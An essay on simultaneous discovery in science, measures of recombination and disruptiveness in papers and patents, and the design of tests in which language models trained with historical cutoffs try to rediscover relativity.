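Availability was high at almost every step, because someone had usually published the missing ingredient a year or two before. It was low for the theory as a whole, because physicists repeatedly needed new measurements, even though the mathematics was mostly old. A person who had read everything in print in early 1899, or a language model with that cutoff, would have had excellent reasons to believe Wien's law. Rubens told Planck his result in conversation, twelve days before Planck presented his formula.

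Altogether, quantum theory probably revised physics more deeply than either theory of relativity did. The work was divided among many people, which made each person's contribution easier to accept.

Discoverers had short leads over their peers. Heisenberg was about six months ahead of Schrödinger, and others proposed spin nine months after Kronig dropped the idea. Without Planck, someone would probably have found an adequate radiation formula within a year or so, since a rival formula already fit the data. The idea of real quanta might have taken until about 1905, when Einstein reached it by way of Wien's law. The first two figures come from the historical record, while the last two are guesses.

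The search was enormous, but many physicists shared it. Planck spent six years on radiation, and physicists later worked with Bohr's orbits for twelve years before abandoning them. In 1924 Bohr, Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average, and experiments refuted the idea within about a year. Their theory was still useful, because Kramers and Heisenberg used its description of an atom as a set of imaginary oscillators, one for each possible jump, in their work on dispersion.

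## Counts of simultaneous discoveries

Heisenberg was about six months ahead of Schrödinger, and others proposed the spinning electron nine months after Kronig gave up the idea. If leads this short are typical, science loses little when any one discoverer is missing. A few well-known cases can't show whether such leads are typical, so sociologists have tried counting simultaneous discoveries. They call a discovery that two or more people made independently a multiple, and one that only one person made a singleton.

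### Merton's claim

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early list in "Are inventions inevitable?" (1922). They went through histories of science and technology and found 148 simultaneous discoveries and inventions, including Newton's and Leibniz's calculus and the telephone. They argued that every generation has plenty of able people, so an invention depends mainly on whether the culture already has its parts.

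The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that this idea was itself a multiple discovery. Macaulay, Engels, Duhem and Einstein had all come upon it, and nobody had developed it much in the forty years since Ogburn and Thomas. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries closely. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine.

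*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's 1961 paper, which proposes that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, most singletons would have been multiples, but a scientist who learns that a rival has published usually drops the project, and historians never hear of it. Merton's evidence included the fact that scientists hurry into print and fight over priority, which suggests that they expect to be overtaken. He also cited Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished in the eighteenth century that other people later made again.

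Merton still thought genius mattered. By his count, Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that were also made independently by others, 30 people in all. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would have made the same discoveries eventually, though not all at once.

Merton's claim is hard to test, because almost any singleton could be a multiple that was cut short. Merton also saw a gap in the argument that multiples show discoveries to be inevitable. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If funders cut the number of people on a problem to avoid duplication, he warned, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

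### What chance would produce

Suppose many people are working near an idea that is ready to be found. Each has a small, independent chance of finding it, and on average μ of them succeed. The number who succeed then follows the Poisson distribution, which also describes how many raindrops land on a paving stone. The chance that exactly k people find the idea is

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

If μ = 1, nobody finds the idea 37% of the time, one person does 37% of the time, and two or more do 26% of the time. A historian would see only the ideas that somebody found, and 42% of those would be multiples. Science would look inevitable even though more than a third of the ideas that were ready had been missed.

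For a discovery to be 99% certain, μ must be about 4.6. Discoveries with four discoverers would then outnumber those with two by nearly two to one, but Merton and Barber's list has 17 with four and 179 with two.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted this model to both lists in a 1978 paper, which he summarises in *Abstracts 1-199*. He found that the model predicted almost all the variation in the number of discoverers. He concluded that many ideas must have gone undiscovered, and that luck plays too large a part for either great minds or social forces alone to explain discovery. In 1979 he repeated this with 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance was again the best explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

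The maximum-likelihood estimate of μ is about 1.7 for Ogburn and Thomas's list, 1.4 for Merton and Barber's, and 0.8 for Simonton's. According to the model, roughly a fifth to nearly half of all ripe ideas went undiscovered. More people searching, or AI systems searching alongside them, would raise μ and lower that share.

But the fit is less impressive than it sounds. Most multiples in every list have just two discoverers, so almost any steeply falling curve will match most of the variation. The table compares the two older lists with two curves fitted to Merton and Barber's 264 cases.

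| Number of discoverers | Ogburn and Thomas | Merton and Barber | Poisson, μ = 1.4 | μ varies between ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 179 | 156 | 167 |
| 3 | 36 | 51 | 73 | 61 |
| 4 | 9 | 17 | 26 | 23 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 or more | 6 | 11 | 2 | 5 |

The Poisson curve predicts too many triplets and far too few of the largest multiples. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found the same long tail in Merton's list, in Simonton's later list of 1,434 multiples, and in two modern datasets. They conclude that Merton was wrong about the mathematics but right that discoveries are inevitable.

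A long tail is what you would expect if many people pursue a few ideas and hardly anyone pursues the rest, so the second half of that claim doesn't follow. The last column assumes this by letting μ follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large. This fits better than a single μ, and it implies that nobody found 63% of the ideas, compared with 25% for the Poisson curve. We can't tell from the lists which figure is closer, because they leave out singletons as well as ideas that nobody had.

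Merton could object that neither curve addresses his point. If a journal announces a discovery within months, the third and fourth people working on it give up, and only two appear on the list. The number of discoverers would then depend on how fast news travels. This is a good objection, and it changes the meaning of μ to the number of people who finish before they hear that someone else has. An idea that nobody found in that time might therefore still have been found ten years later.

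### Did they find the same thing?

All these calculations assume that everyone listed in the same row made the same discovery. Kuhn examined this assumption in a 1959 essay on the conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes form but never appears or disappears. He named twelve Europeans who grasped some essential part of the principle by about 1850. Four of them, Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz, announced it in general form between 1842 and 1847.

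Mayer, Joule and Helmholtz reached the conservation of energy by very different routes. Mayer, a ship's doctor, noticed in Java that his patients' venous blood was unusually red, and reasoned that in a hot climate the body burns less food to keep warm. Joule, a brewer's son in Manchester, measured how much heat mechanical work produced. Helmholtz derived the principle from the forces between particles. Others on Kuhn's list, such as Michael Faraday and William Grove, held that electricity, heat and motion could turn into one another, but had no general quantitative law.

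Kuhn found that hardly any two of the twelve had said the same thing. People could look back and see a single discovery only after physicists had put the parts together. Mayer's and Joule's results are at least comparable. Mayer calculated that the heat needed to warm a quantity of water by one degree Celsius could raise that water 365 metres. Joule's experiments of 1843 gave about 460 metres, and the modern figure is 427. Kuhn thought the twelve had appeared so close together because they shared a background. The battery, invented in 1800, had led to a series of new ways of converting one effect into another, engineers wanted to know how much work an engine could do, and German philosophers taught that a single force underlies all of nature.

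Darwin's and Wallace's theories match much better. When Wallace's essay reached him in June 1858, Darwin wrote to Lyell that Wallace "could not have made a better short abstract" of Darwin's own unpublished sketch of 1842. But Darwin argued from what breeders do with pigeons and cattle, while Wallace thought domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones. Some historians also think Wallace had in mind competition between varieties more than between individuals. Still, both gave up the idea that species are fixed and explained how new ones arise by the survival of variants that suit their surroundings.

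It is less clear how independent Darwin and Wallace were. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes in the *London Review of Books* that both grew up on an island "riven with industrial competition", and that both remembered Malthus at the critical moment. An anonymous bestseller of 1844, *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, had already made evolution a topic of conversation. Because both men drew the same conclusion from Malthus, their discoveries were not fully independent.

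The case also shows how much a lead depends on whether you measure from the idea or from publication. Darwin had the idea in 1838, about twenty years before Wallace, but the two published together. The Scottish landowner Patrick Matthew had already published a version of natural selection in 1831, in a book on timber for warships, but Darwin learned of it only in 1860. Merton's account allows for such cases, since he held that a discovery matters little until it reaches other scientists, and that it is more likely to reach them if a second or third person also makes it.

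Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is the usual example of a discovery that went unnoticed. In 1866 he reported that when he crossed pea plants, traits appeared in their offspring in simple ratios. In the second generation, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, or nearly three to one. According to the usual story, biologists ignored him until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak independently found the same laws within a few months.

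The sociologist Augustine Brannigan disputed this story in 1979. He argued that Mendel's contemporaries had understood his paper well enough as a sound study of hybrids, which was how Mendel himself had presented it. The paper became the founding paper of genetics in 1900. De Vries had just published before Correns, and Correns named the law after Mendel, which denied de Vries credit for discovering it too. Brannigan may underrate how original Mendel's ratios were. But on his account, Mendel and his rediscoverers were answering different questions, and the 34-year gap is how long the question took to change.

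It is also doubtful that three people independently rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900. Historians have questioned whether Tschermak understood the ratios at all. In 1995 Hans-Jörg Rheinberger showed from Correns's notes that Correns had read Mendel's paper in 1896, before the time when he said the explanation came to him. The rediscovery should therefore be counted as at most two independent discoveries, and perhaps fewer.

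The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that entries in Ogburn and Thomas's list often name a type of invention, and that the individual inventions under the heading differed. For example, Joseph Swan's early light bulbs had a thick carbon rod that needed a large current, while Thomas Edison designed a thin, high-resistance filament as part of a workable electricity supply, so that a power station could run thousands of lamps without an impractical amount of copper. The usual argument, which The Psychologist sets out, is that the lamp had become inevitable because both men patented lamps in 1879, but this overlooks the difference between their designs.

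Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in 1983. He argued that a scientist should get credit for a discovery only if it was the central message of the work, not just an idea in one paragraph. By this standard, he denied that other economists had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment. The test would keep Darwin and Wallace but remove Matthew, who put natural selection in an appendix, and most of Kuhn's twelve. It seems right for a count meant to show when an idea was ready to be discovered, but it requires someone to judge the central message of each work, and few of the people who compiled lists did so.

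Counts of simultaneous discoveries don't show how much a discovery revised earlier beliefs, because the lists record names and dates but not the beliefs people gave up. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently abandoned an axiom of Euclid's that mathematicians had trusted for two thousand years, while Edison and Swan didn't have to abandon any established belief to make the light bulb. Each pair still counts as one simultaneous discovery. Whether Poincaré and Einstein belong in a list depends on whether the entry reads "Lorentz transformations" or "relativity of time".

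### From famous cases to a census

A list of simultaneous discoveries isn't enough to work out how common they are, because you also need to know how many discoveries had only one discoverer. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews the studies that have tried to find out.

Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American scientists and mathematicians in 1966. Of these, 63% said that at least once in their careers someone else had published their result first, which scientists now call being scooped. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were on average halfway through those projects, the chance of being scooped was about 2.5% per project.

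Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a better source in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers normally deposit a finished structure in a shared database before publishing, and it stays confidential until the paper comes out. This let Hill and Stein see when two teams had unknowingly completed the same work, including the losers that Merton said would vanish from the record. Between 1999 and 2017, this happened for 2.9% of proteins. The losing team usually still published, and its paper got about 20% fewer citations than the winner's.

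Other methods give similar or lower figures. Deryc Painter and colleagues found that 5.6% of the technical terms new to evolutionary medicine appeared in more than one paper in their first year, though some of those papers shared an author. Until 2013, the American patent office held a formal contest when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided only 1,329 of these contests between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from a similar period.

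Michaël Bikard searched for "idea twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery. Two papers are probably twins if authors keep citing them side by side in the same bracket. His program found 10,927 such pairs in a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The paired papers had similar texts, and journals had often printed them back to back. The method only works when both papers have several citations and the full text of the citing articles is available, so it can find good examples of simultaneous discovery but can't show how common they are.

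Two newer attempts use citations differently. Li, Lin and Wu used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. They took 12,564 influential papers with high scores and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier paper. They counted the papers in each group as multiples and treated the groups as evidence that breakthroughs usually come in multiples.

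Their grouping is too broad for that. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, where James Watson and Francis Crick's paper and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's both displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken triple helix. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin and Gosling's X-ray results, and the two papers appeared in the same issue of *Nature* by arrangement. The papers would therefore be a poor guide to what would have happened if either pair had worked alone.

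The index is also unreliable for simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that when one of two papers reporting the same discovery cites the other, that one citation can move the citing paper's score from the maximum of 1 to the minimum of −1. The ten landmark papers on which the index disagreed most with their own measure all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs.

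Their alternative gives every paper two positions on a map of science, one based on the work that led up to it and the other on the work that followed. Two papers probably report the same discovery if their positions based on later work nearly coincide. But Kim and colleagues call a breakthrough simultaneous whether different people reached it independently or the same authors split it across two papers. Anyone who uses the method to count multiples therefore has to check the pairs and exclude the split results.

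Even with careful checking, a count of simultaneous discoveries depends on what qualifies as independent. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that developed similar mathematics for systems close to sudden change, such as power grids before a blackout or traffic before a jam. It counts six to twelve convergent discoveries, depending on how strictly one defines independence. Even its clearest cases include neuroscientists who cited Per Bak, a physicist known for that kind of mathematics, and medical researchers who worked with someone trained in physics.

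### How long a missing discovery would wait

A rate of scooping implies a rough lead time. Clancy supposes that a project takes a year and has a 3% chance of being scooped in that time. If the researcher drops the project and the chance stays at 3% a year, the probability that nobody else has published the result after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. The median wait is about 23 years. At 2% a year, the twenty-year probability rises to 67%.

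These figures are for ordinary papers, and more researchers work on important problems. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that two teams had solved also drew more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the probability that it is still undiscovered after twenty years falls to 12%, and the typical wait falls to under seven years. Clancy made up the 10%, but some such increase would explain why famous discoveries are so often multiples when so few ordinary ones are.

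A constant chance is a crude assumption, since new instruments and results can make an old idea easier to find. Wars provide a more direct test. If singletons are multiples that publication cut short, two scientific communities that can't read each other's papers should keep making the same discoveries. After the First World War began, citations to work from the other side fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared paper titles and found that the two sides' topics grew less similar with each year of the war.

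Mathematicians were separated for longer during the Cold War. Andrey Kolmogorov and his students in Moscow built up whole areas that Americans had barely touched. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he found that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on similar problems. But Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently founded the theory of NP-completeness within about two years of each other in the early 1970s. The theory explains why thousands of hard computing problems are equivalent, and many mathematicians on both sides already cared about those problems.

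That difference fits Clancy's conclusion that the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only later. Few people will be looking for them, so if one person gives up, it may be a long time before someone else succeeds. Mendel's ratios look like such a discovery, and so does the framework of general relativity, which no one but Einstein is known to have been pursuing in 1907. Electron spin was at little risk because many physicists already wanted to explain the same doubled lines.

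## Recombination measured in millions of papers and patents

Lists of simultaneous discoveries cover discoveries that became famous, but if new ideas are combinations of old ones, ordinary research should also combine old ideas. Research papers cite the earlier work they used, and patents carry codes for the technologies in them, so researchers can analyze millions of documents by computer to see which earlier work or technologies each one combined and how unusual the combination was.

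### Pairs of journals

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For every pair of works in a list, they recorded which two journals the works came from. A paper with 30 references has 435 such pairs.

Two journals may often appear together just because both are large. To allow for this, a computer shuffled all the citations at random, but kept the number of citations each paper made and received, and their spread over time. Repeated shuffling shows how often a pair would occur by chance. The score for a pair is

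z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

If chance would produce 100 pairings, with a standard deviation of 10, and the real literature has 300, then z = 20. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, so authors cited the second pair together much less often than chance would predict.

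Most papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median z above 99.5, and fewer than 3% had a median below zero. Uzzi and colleagues also looked at each paper's more unusual pairings, using its 10th-percentile z, which was negative for about 41% of papers. They then counted hits, the 5% of papers most cited after eight years.

| Typical pairings | Unusual end of the pairings | Hits per 100 papers |
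|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 9.11 |
| More conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 5.82 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 5.33 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 2.05 |

Papers that combined mostly familiar material with a few unusual pairings were the most likely to be hits. This supports the recombination view, but only for good papers in general. One paper in twenty counts as a hit here, and hardly any of those resemble relativity. The data also omit unusual combinations that researchers tried but never published, so they can't show that trying one is likely to succeed.

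The measured trend also depends on the baseline. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that unusual pairings were becoming rarer relative to a chance level they recalculated for each period. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) finds that without that recalculation, average unusualness rises.

### Keywords and outsiders

Journal names are only a rough guide to a paper's ideas, so Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used keywords as well as cited journals. They analyzed 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Their model places keywords that often occur together close to each other on a map. It assigns a higher probability to a combination appearing in next year's papers if the keywords are close together and already popular.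 A combination is surprising if the model gave it a low probability.

Shi and Evans gave the model pairs of keyword combinations, one a real combination from the following year and the other random. The model ranked the real one as more likely at least 95% of the time. This test is easier than it sounds because most random combinations are nonsense, but the result still shows that scientists mostly combine things that are already near each other.

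Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to reach the top 10% by citations, and those with the most surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were extreme in both ways reached the top 10%. The two kinds of surprise were almost unrelated. For example, one of the fifteen most cited papers ever describes a program for searching DNA and protein databases. It ranked in the 97th percentile for how surprising its mix of cited journals was, but only in the 15th for its keywords.

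Nobel-winning papers in medicine had surprising combinations of keywords, but the mix of journals they cited was more ordinary than average. Shi and Evans think this is because prize committees undervalue work that crosses between fields. Many deep discoveries may also need little from outside their own field. Special relativity, for example, drew almost entirely on physics.

Shi and Evans also looked at who made the surprising combinations. Authors benefited somewhat from varied careers or a mixed team, but more from publishing in a field far from their own. Papers whose authors had moved furthest from their own fields were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. This fits Kuhn's remark that people who invent new paradigms are often new to the field. However, the finding covers only outsiders who got published, and editors may well hold outsiders to a higher standard.

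### Two centuries of patents

The American patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring and testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. There are about 161,000 codes, in 474 classes. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) tracks these codes through all patents from 1790 to 2010.

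Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, technology codes and combinations of codes grew together. After that, new codes arrived much more slowly, but about 60% of patents still had a set of codes that no earlier patent had. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now rely almost entirely on combining existing technologies.

Hindsight may explain part of the slowdown. When the patent office creates a code, examiners go back and apply it to every earlier patent that fits. A code created in 1950 can therefore first appear on a patent from 1860, even if nobody in 1860 saw a separate technology there. This makes the ingredients of later inventions look older and more available than they were.

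The codes can also make a major invention look narrow. The patent for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, has 24 codes, 20 of them in the same class.

*Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (Fleming, 2001) measured an invention's usefulness by the citations it received from later patents. Inventors who experimented with unfamiliar components and combinations produced less useful inventions on average, but the usefulness of their inventions varied more.

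Greater variation can produce more breakthroughs even when the average is lower. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the usefulness of familiar combinations follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the usefulness of new combinations follows one with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If a breakthrough needs a score above 3, about one familiar combination in 740 qualifies, compared with about one new combination in 100. New combinations are therefore the better choice for someone who wants a breakthrough and can tolerate failures, though familiar ones are better for making a reliable product.

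In *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention*, Arts and Veugelers (2015) studied 26 years of biotechnology patents. They found that new combinations of familiar components were more useful on average, failed less often and were more likely to be breakthroughs. This result and the less favorable one before it could both be right if most failures come from components that inventors don't yet understand.

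### More pairs than anyone can test

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* compares research to plant breeding, where breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones that they can cross again. If there are n ideas, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2.

Ten ideas form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The patent office's 161,000 codes form nearly 13 billion pairs, not counting sets of three or more.

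A small example shows why this abundance doesn't lead to explosive growth. Suppose a field starts with 100 ideas, one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea, and researchers can test 5,000 pairs a year. In the first year they test every pair and gain about 50 ideas. They now have 150 ideas and over 6,000 untested pairs, more than they can test in a year. After twenty years they have about 1,100 ideas and 604,000 pairs, of which they have tested only a sixth.

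From the second year on, the field gains 50 ideas a year, no matter how many pairs are waiting to be tested. Doubling the number of tests would double that gain, as would choosing pairs twice as likely to work, but doubling the initial stock of ideas would not change it. The same would be true of an AI system that proposed combinations faster than anyone could test them.

Inventors are selective about which technologies they combine. Youn and colleagues point out that 40% of patents reuse an existing combination of technology codes, which would almost never happen if inventors picked at random from all possible combinations. Many of the combinations they skip are useless, but patent records can't show how many of the others would have worked.

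### Are breakthroughs getting rarer?

Park, Leahey and Funk's 2023 paper in *Nature* was mainly about the disruption index, which Li, Lin and Wu used to look for multiples. Park and his co-authors calculated it for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported a steep fall since the middle of the twentieth century. The index sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite a given paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. The score is

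(F − B)/(F + B + R).

If F = 60, B = 20 and R = 120, the score is 0.2. The idea is that when a discovery replaces earlier work, people stop citing that work.

A paper with no references has no B or R, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the 2023 paper's charts, although its averages still included them. When they removed these papers, the decline in science almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank too. They also checked 100 papers that an open database listed as having no references and found that 93 did have some. On this account, the apparent decline is mostly a result of databases recording references more completely over time.

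*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, along with a reply. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of the critics work, still says correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. But the published title says only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, which is a weaker claim than the title of the 2024 version.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defend their result. They found that a fifth of the critics' open database was not research. The non-research items included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the Captain Underpants children's books. Web of Science, the database behind the original result, contained 48 of the critics' 100 papers and had the references for 45 of those. Average disruptiveness in the critics' own data still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 when papers without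 references were excluded.

The reply is convincing about the quality of the critics' data but less convincing about the size of the decline, because the critics also removed the top scores from the Web of Science data, and the fall in the average almost disappeared there too. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of scale. Most scores are close to zero, so a small change in a paper's score can move it far in the ranking.

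Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the disruption score should fall as reference lists grow, even when no references are missing. The more works a paper cites, the more likely later authors are to cite at least one of them. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. For patents, Petersen and colleagues report that Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, restored many missing citations and found disruption increasing in several computing-related fields.

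*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The list is less independent than it looks, because Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors and many of the studies use versions of the same citation-based index. Measures that don't use citations are better evidence. One, based on the wording of American patents, had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

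Another study found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. INSEAD, Park's business school, also describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a growing literature. If so, scientists are publishing far more ordinary papers and about as many important ones as before. That would still mean a decline in productivity, since there are now many more scientists.

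The disruption index may not measure breakthroughs. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, relabelled a chart from a recent paper that used the index to compare countries. Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems cite differently. They also point to a finding that most breakthroughs answer an existing question and agree with the current literature, which makes them normal science in Kuhn's sense.

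Alternative indices don't settle the matter. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) compared eight of them on 10.7 million papers. The standard index tends to be lower for papers with long reference lists, while one alternative tends to be higher.

### Scoring the relativity paper

Einstein's June 1905 paper mentions Lorentz but has no reference list, so a study like Uzzi's would have no pairs of journals to score. The disruption index would give the paper a perfect 1 after a single citation, as it would any work without references, however minor. If papers without references were excluded, as the critics propose, it would have no score.

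Park and colleagues defend keeping papers with no references because some of the most important papers cite nothing, such as the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete. That is a good reason to keep them, but an empty reference list is not evidence that a paper changed anything.

Suppose someone added Lorentz's 1895 book to the references of Einstein's paper. Physicists spoke for some years of a "Lorentz-Einstein theory", so many would have cited both men. If 10 later papers cited only Einstein, 30 cited both and 60 cited only Lorentz, the score would be (10 − 30)/100 = −0.2. That one added reference would change the paper's rating from the most disruptive possible to mildly consolidating Lorentz's work.

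Keywords would do no better. The obvious ones are electrodynamics, the relativity principle, clocks and light signals, and Poincaré had already brought these together by 1904. A model like Shi and Evans's might have scored the combination as surprising in Poincaré's work and less so in Einstein's. Einstein's main change was to treat local time as simply time, which keywords would miss because both papers would have had "time" as a keyword.

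## How to design a test with a knowledge cutoff

A model trained only on what was in print before relativity might show whether someone who had read all of it could have found the theory, because researchers can repeat the attempt as often as they like. Citations and keywords can't show this. The test's result will depend on the cutoff date, what the researchers tell the model and what they accept as an answer.

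### Three proposals

The AI researcher Owain Evans gave vintage language models their name. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, suggests stopping the training data in 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD and seeing whether the model can reach ideas that people had later. It need not produce a whole theory. Researchers could show the model a passage from Einstein's 1905 paper and calculate

surprise = −log₂(probability of the passage) / length of the passage.

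If a few hints make the model assign a much higher probability to Einstein's passage, his theory was probably close to what was already in its training data. Einstein's wording would also affect the probability, so the researchers would need a passage in the same style with incorrect physics for comparison.

Hassabis proposed his test in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily, he said that if a system trained on knowledge up to 1911 could derive general relativity by itself, "that would be AGI". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also suggested a 1901 cutoff for special relativity. He described the goal slightly differently to Big Technology, as finding relativity with the information that Einstein had.

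David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a more detailed protocol in May 2026. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers beforehand, and assembles the knowledge that preceded it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test. The testers explain which problems scientists of the time wanted to solve. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment that people had done or could have done at the time, the team supplies it. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

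### Which year to stop at

Einstein had published the equivalence principle by 1911, so a model with that cutoff would be continuing his work on general relativity. A model with a cutoff at the end of 1906 would have to find the principle itself. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly deduce the theory from Einstein's assumptions, and that the bottleneck is finding them. If he is right, Hassabis's 1911 cutoff removes much of the difficulty by giving the model one of those assumptions.

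His 1901 cutoff for special relativity is a better choice. Local time and the light-signal procedure were in print by then, but Poincaré had not yet published his statement of the relativity principle or his corrected transformations. The cutoff is also fairly close to the information Einstein had, since he said he knew Lorentz's work only up to 1895. But Einstein had read Poincaré's 1902 book and could talk to Besso, while the model would have been trained on Larmor and thousands of other authors.

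Dates are easy to get wrong even for recent ideas. Evans lists quantum computing and behavioural economics among the ideas a model with a 1989 cutoff might reinvent. But David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, and in 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published their best-known theory of how people choose.

A cutoff date also doesn't guarantee that the model has read everything published before it. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a collection of 54 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), all in English. Only 70 million of them, or 0.13%, come from Royal Society papers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with a 1930 cutoff that also learned mainly from English text. Einstein wrote in German, and his 1911 paper on gravity and light did not appear in English until 1923. Ricci and Levi-Civita published their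 tensor calculus in French. An English-only model with a 1911 cutoff might therefore have to invent the equivalence principle and much of the mathematics itself.

### How much to tell the system

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios and products in tables of numbers. Kepler's third law, for example, relates a planet's distance from the sun (D, in units of the earth's distance) to its period (P, in years). For Jupiter, D³ = 5.20³ and P² = 11.86², which both come to about 141. The ratio D³/P² is about 1 for the other planets too, so a program that tries powers and ratios will find the law. But someone had to give the program those two columns and leave out everything else Kepler had tried, including musical harmonies.

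A prompt in words can give away just as much. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tested it on relativity and quantum theory. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Hla's prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which contains most of the equivalence principle.

Benrimoh and his colleagues warn against accidentally guiding the system, but their own example does so. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, which the new theory predicted and nobody had observed in 1905. A fairer prompt would ask why no experiment could detect the earth's motion through the ether, a question physicists were already asking.

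Even a fair question narrows the search greatly. In the made-up field with a thousand live ideas, there were 8.25 trillion ways to choose five of them. If the prompt mentions three of the right five, only 997 × 996 / 2 = 496,506 pairs remain, about one seventeen-millionth as many. Testers could measure how many hints a system needs by starting with none and adding them one at a time in a fixed order. The hardest version would ask only which part of current physics most needs changing.

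The experts who supply experimental results can also give too much help. A system with a 1911 cutoff might ask how far the sun bends starlight. Astronomers could have measured this in 1914 if the war had not stopped them, so under the protocol the experts should probably answer 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein never had that number while working on the theory, and it would have pointed to his mistake about flat space. It would be fairer to supply only results that someone had obtained by then.

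### What counts as an answer

Under the most lenient standard, a model would pass by producing a suggestive phrase. Poincaré would have met that standard in 1902, when he wrote that there is no absolute time, but he still believed in true time ten years later.

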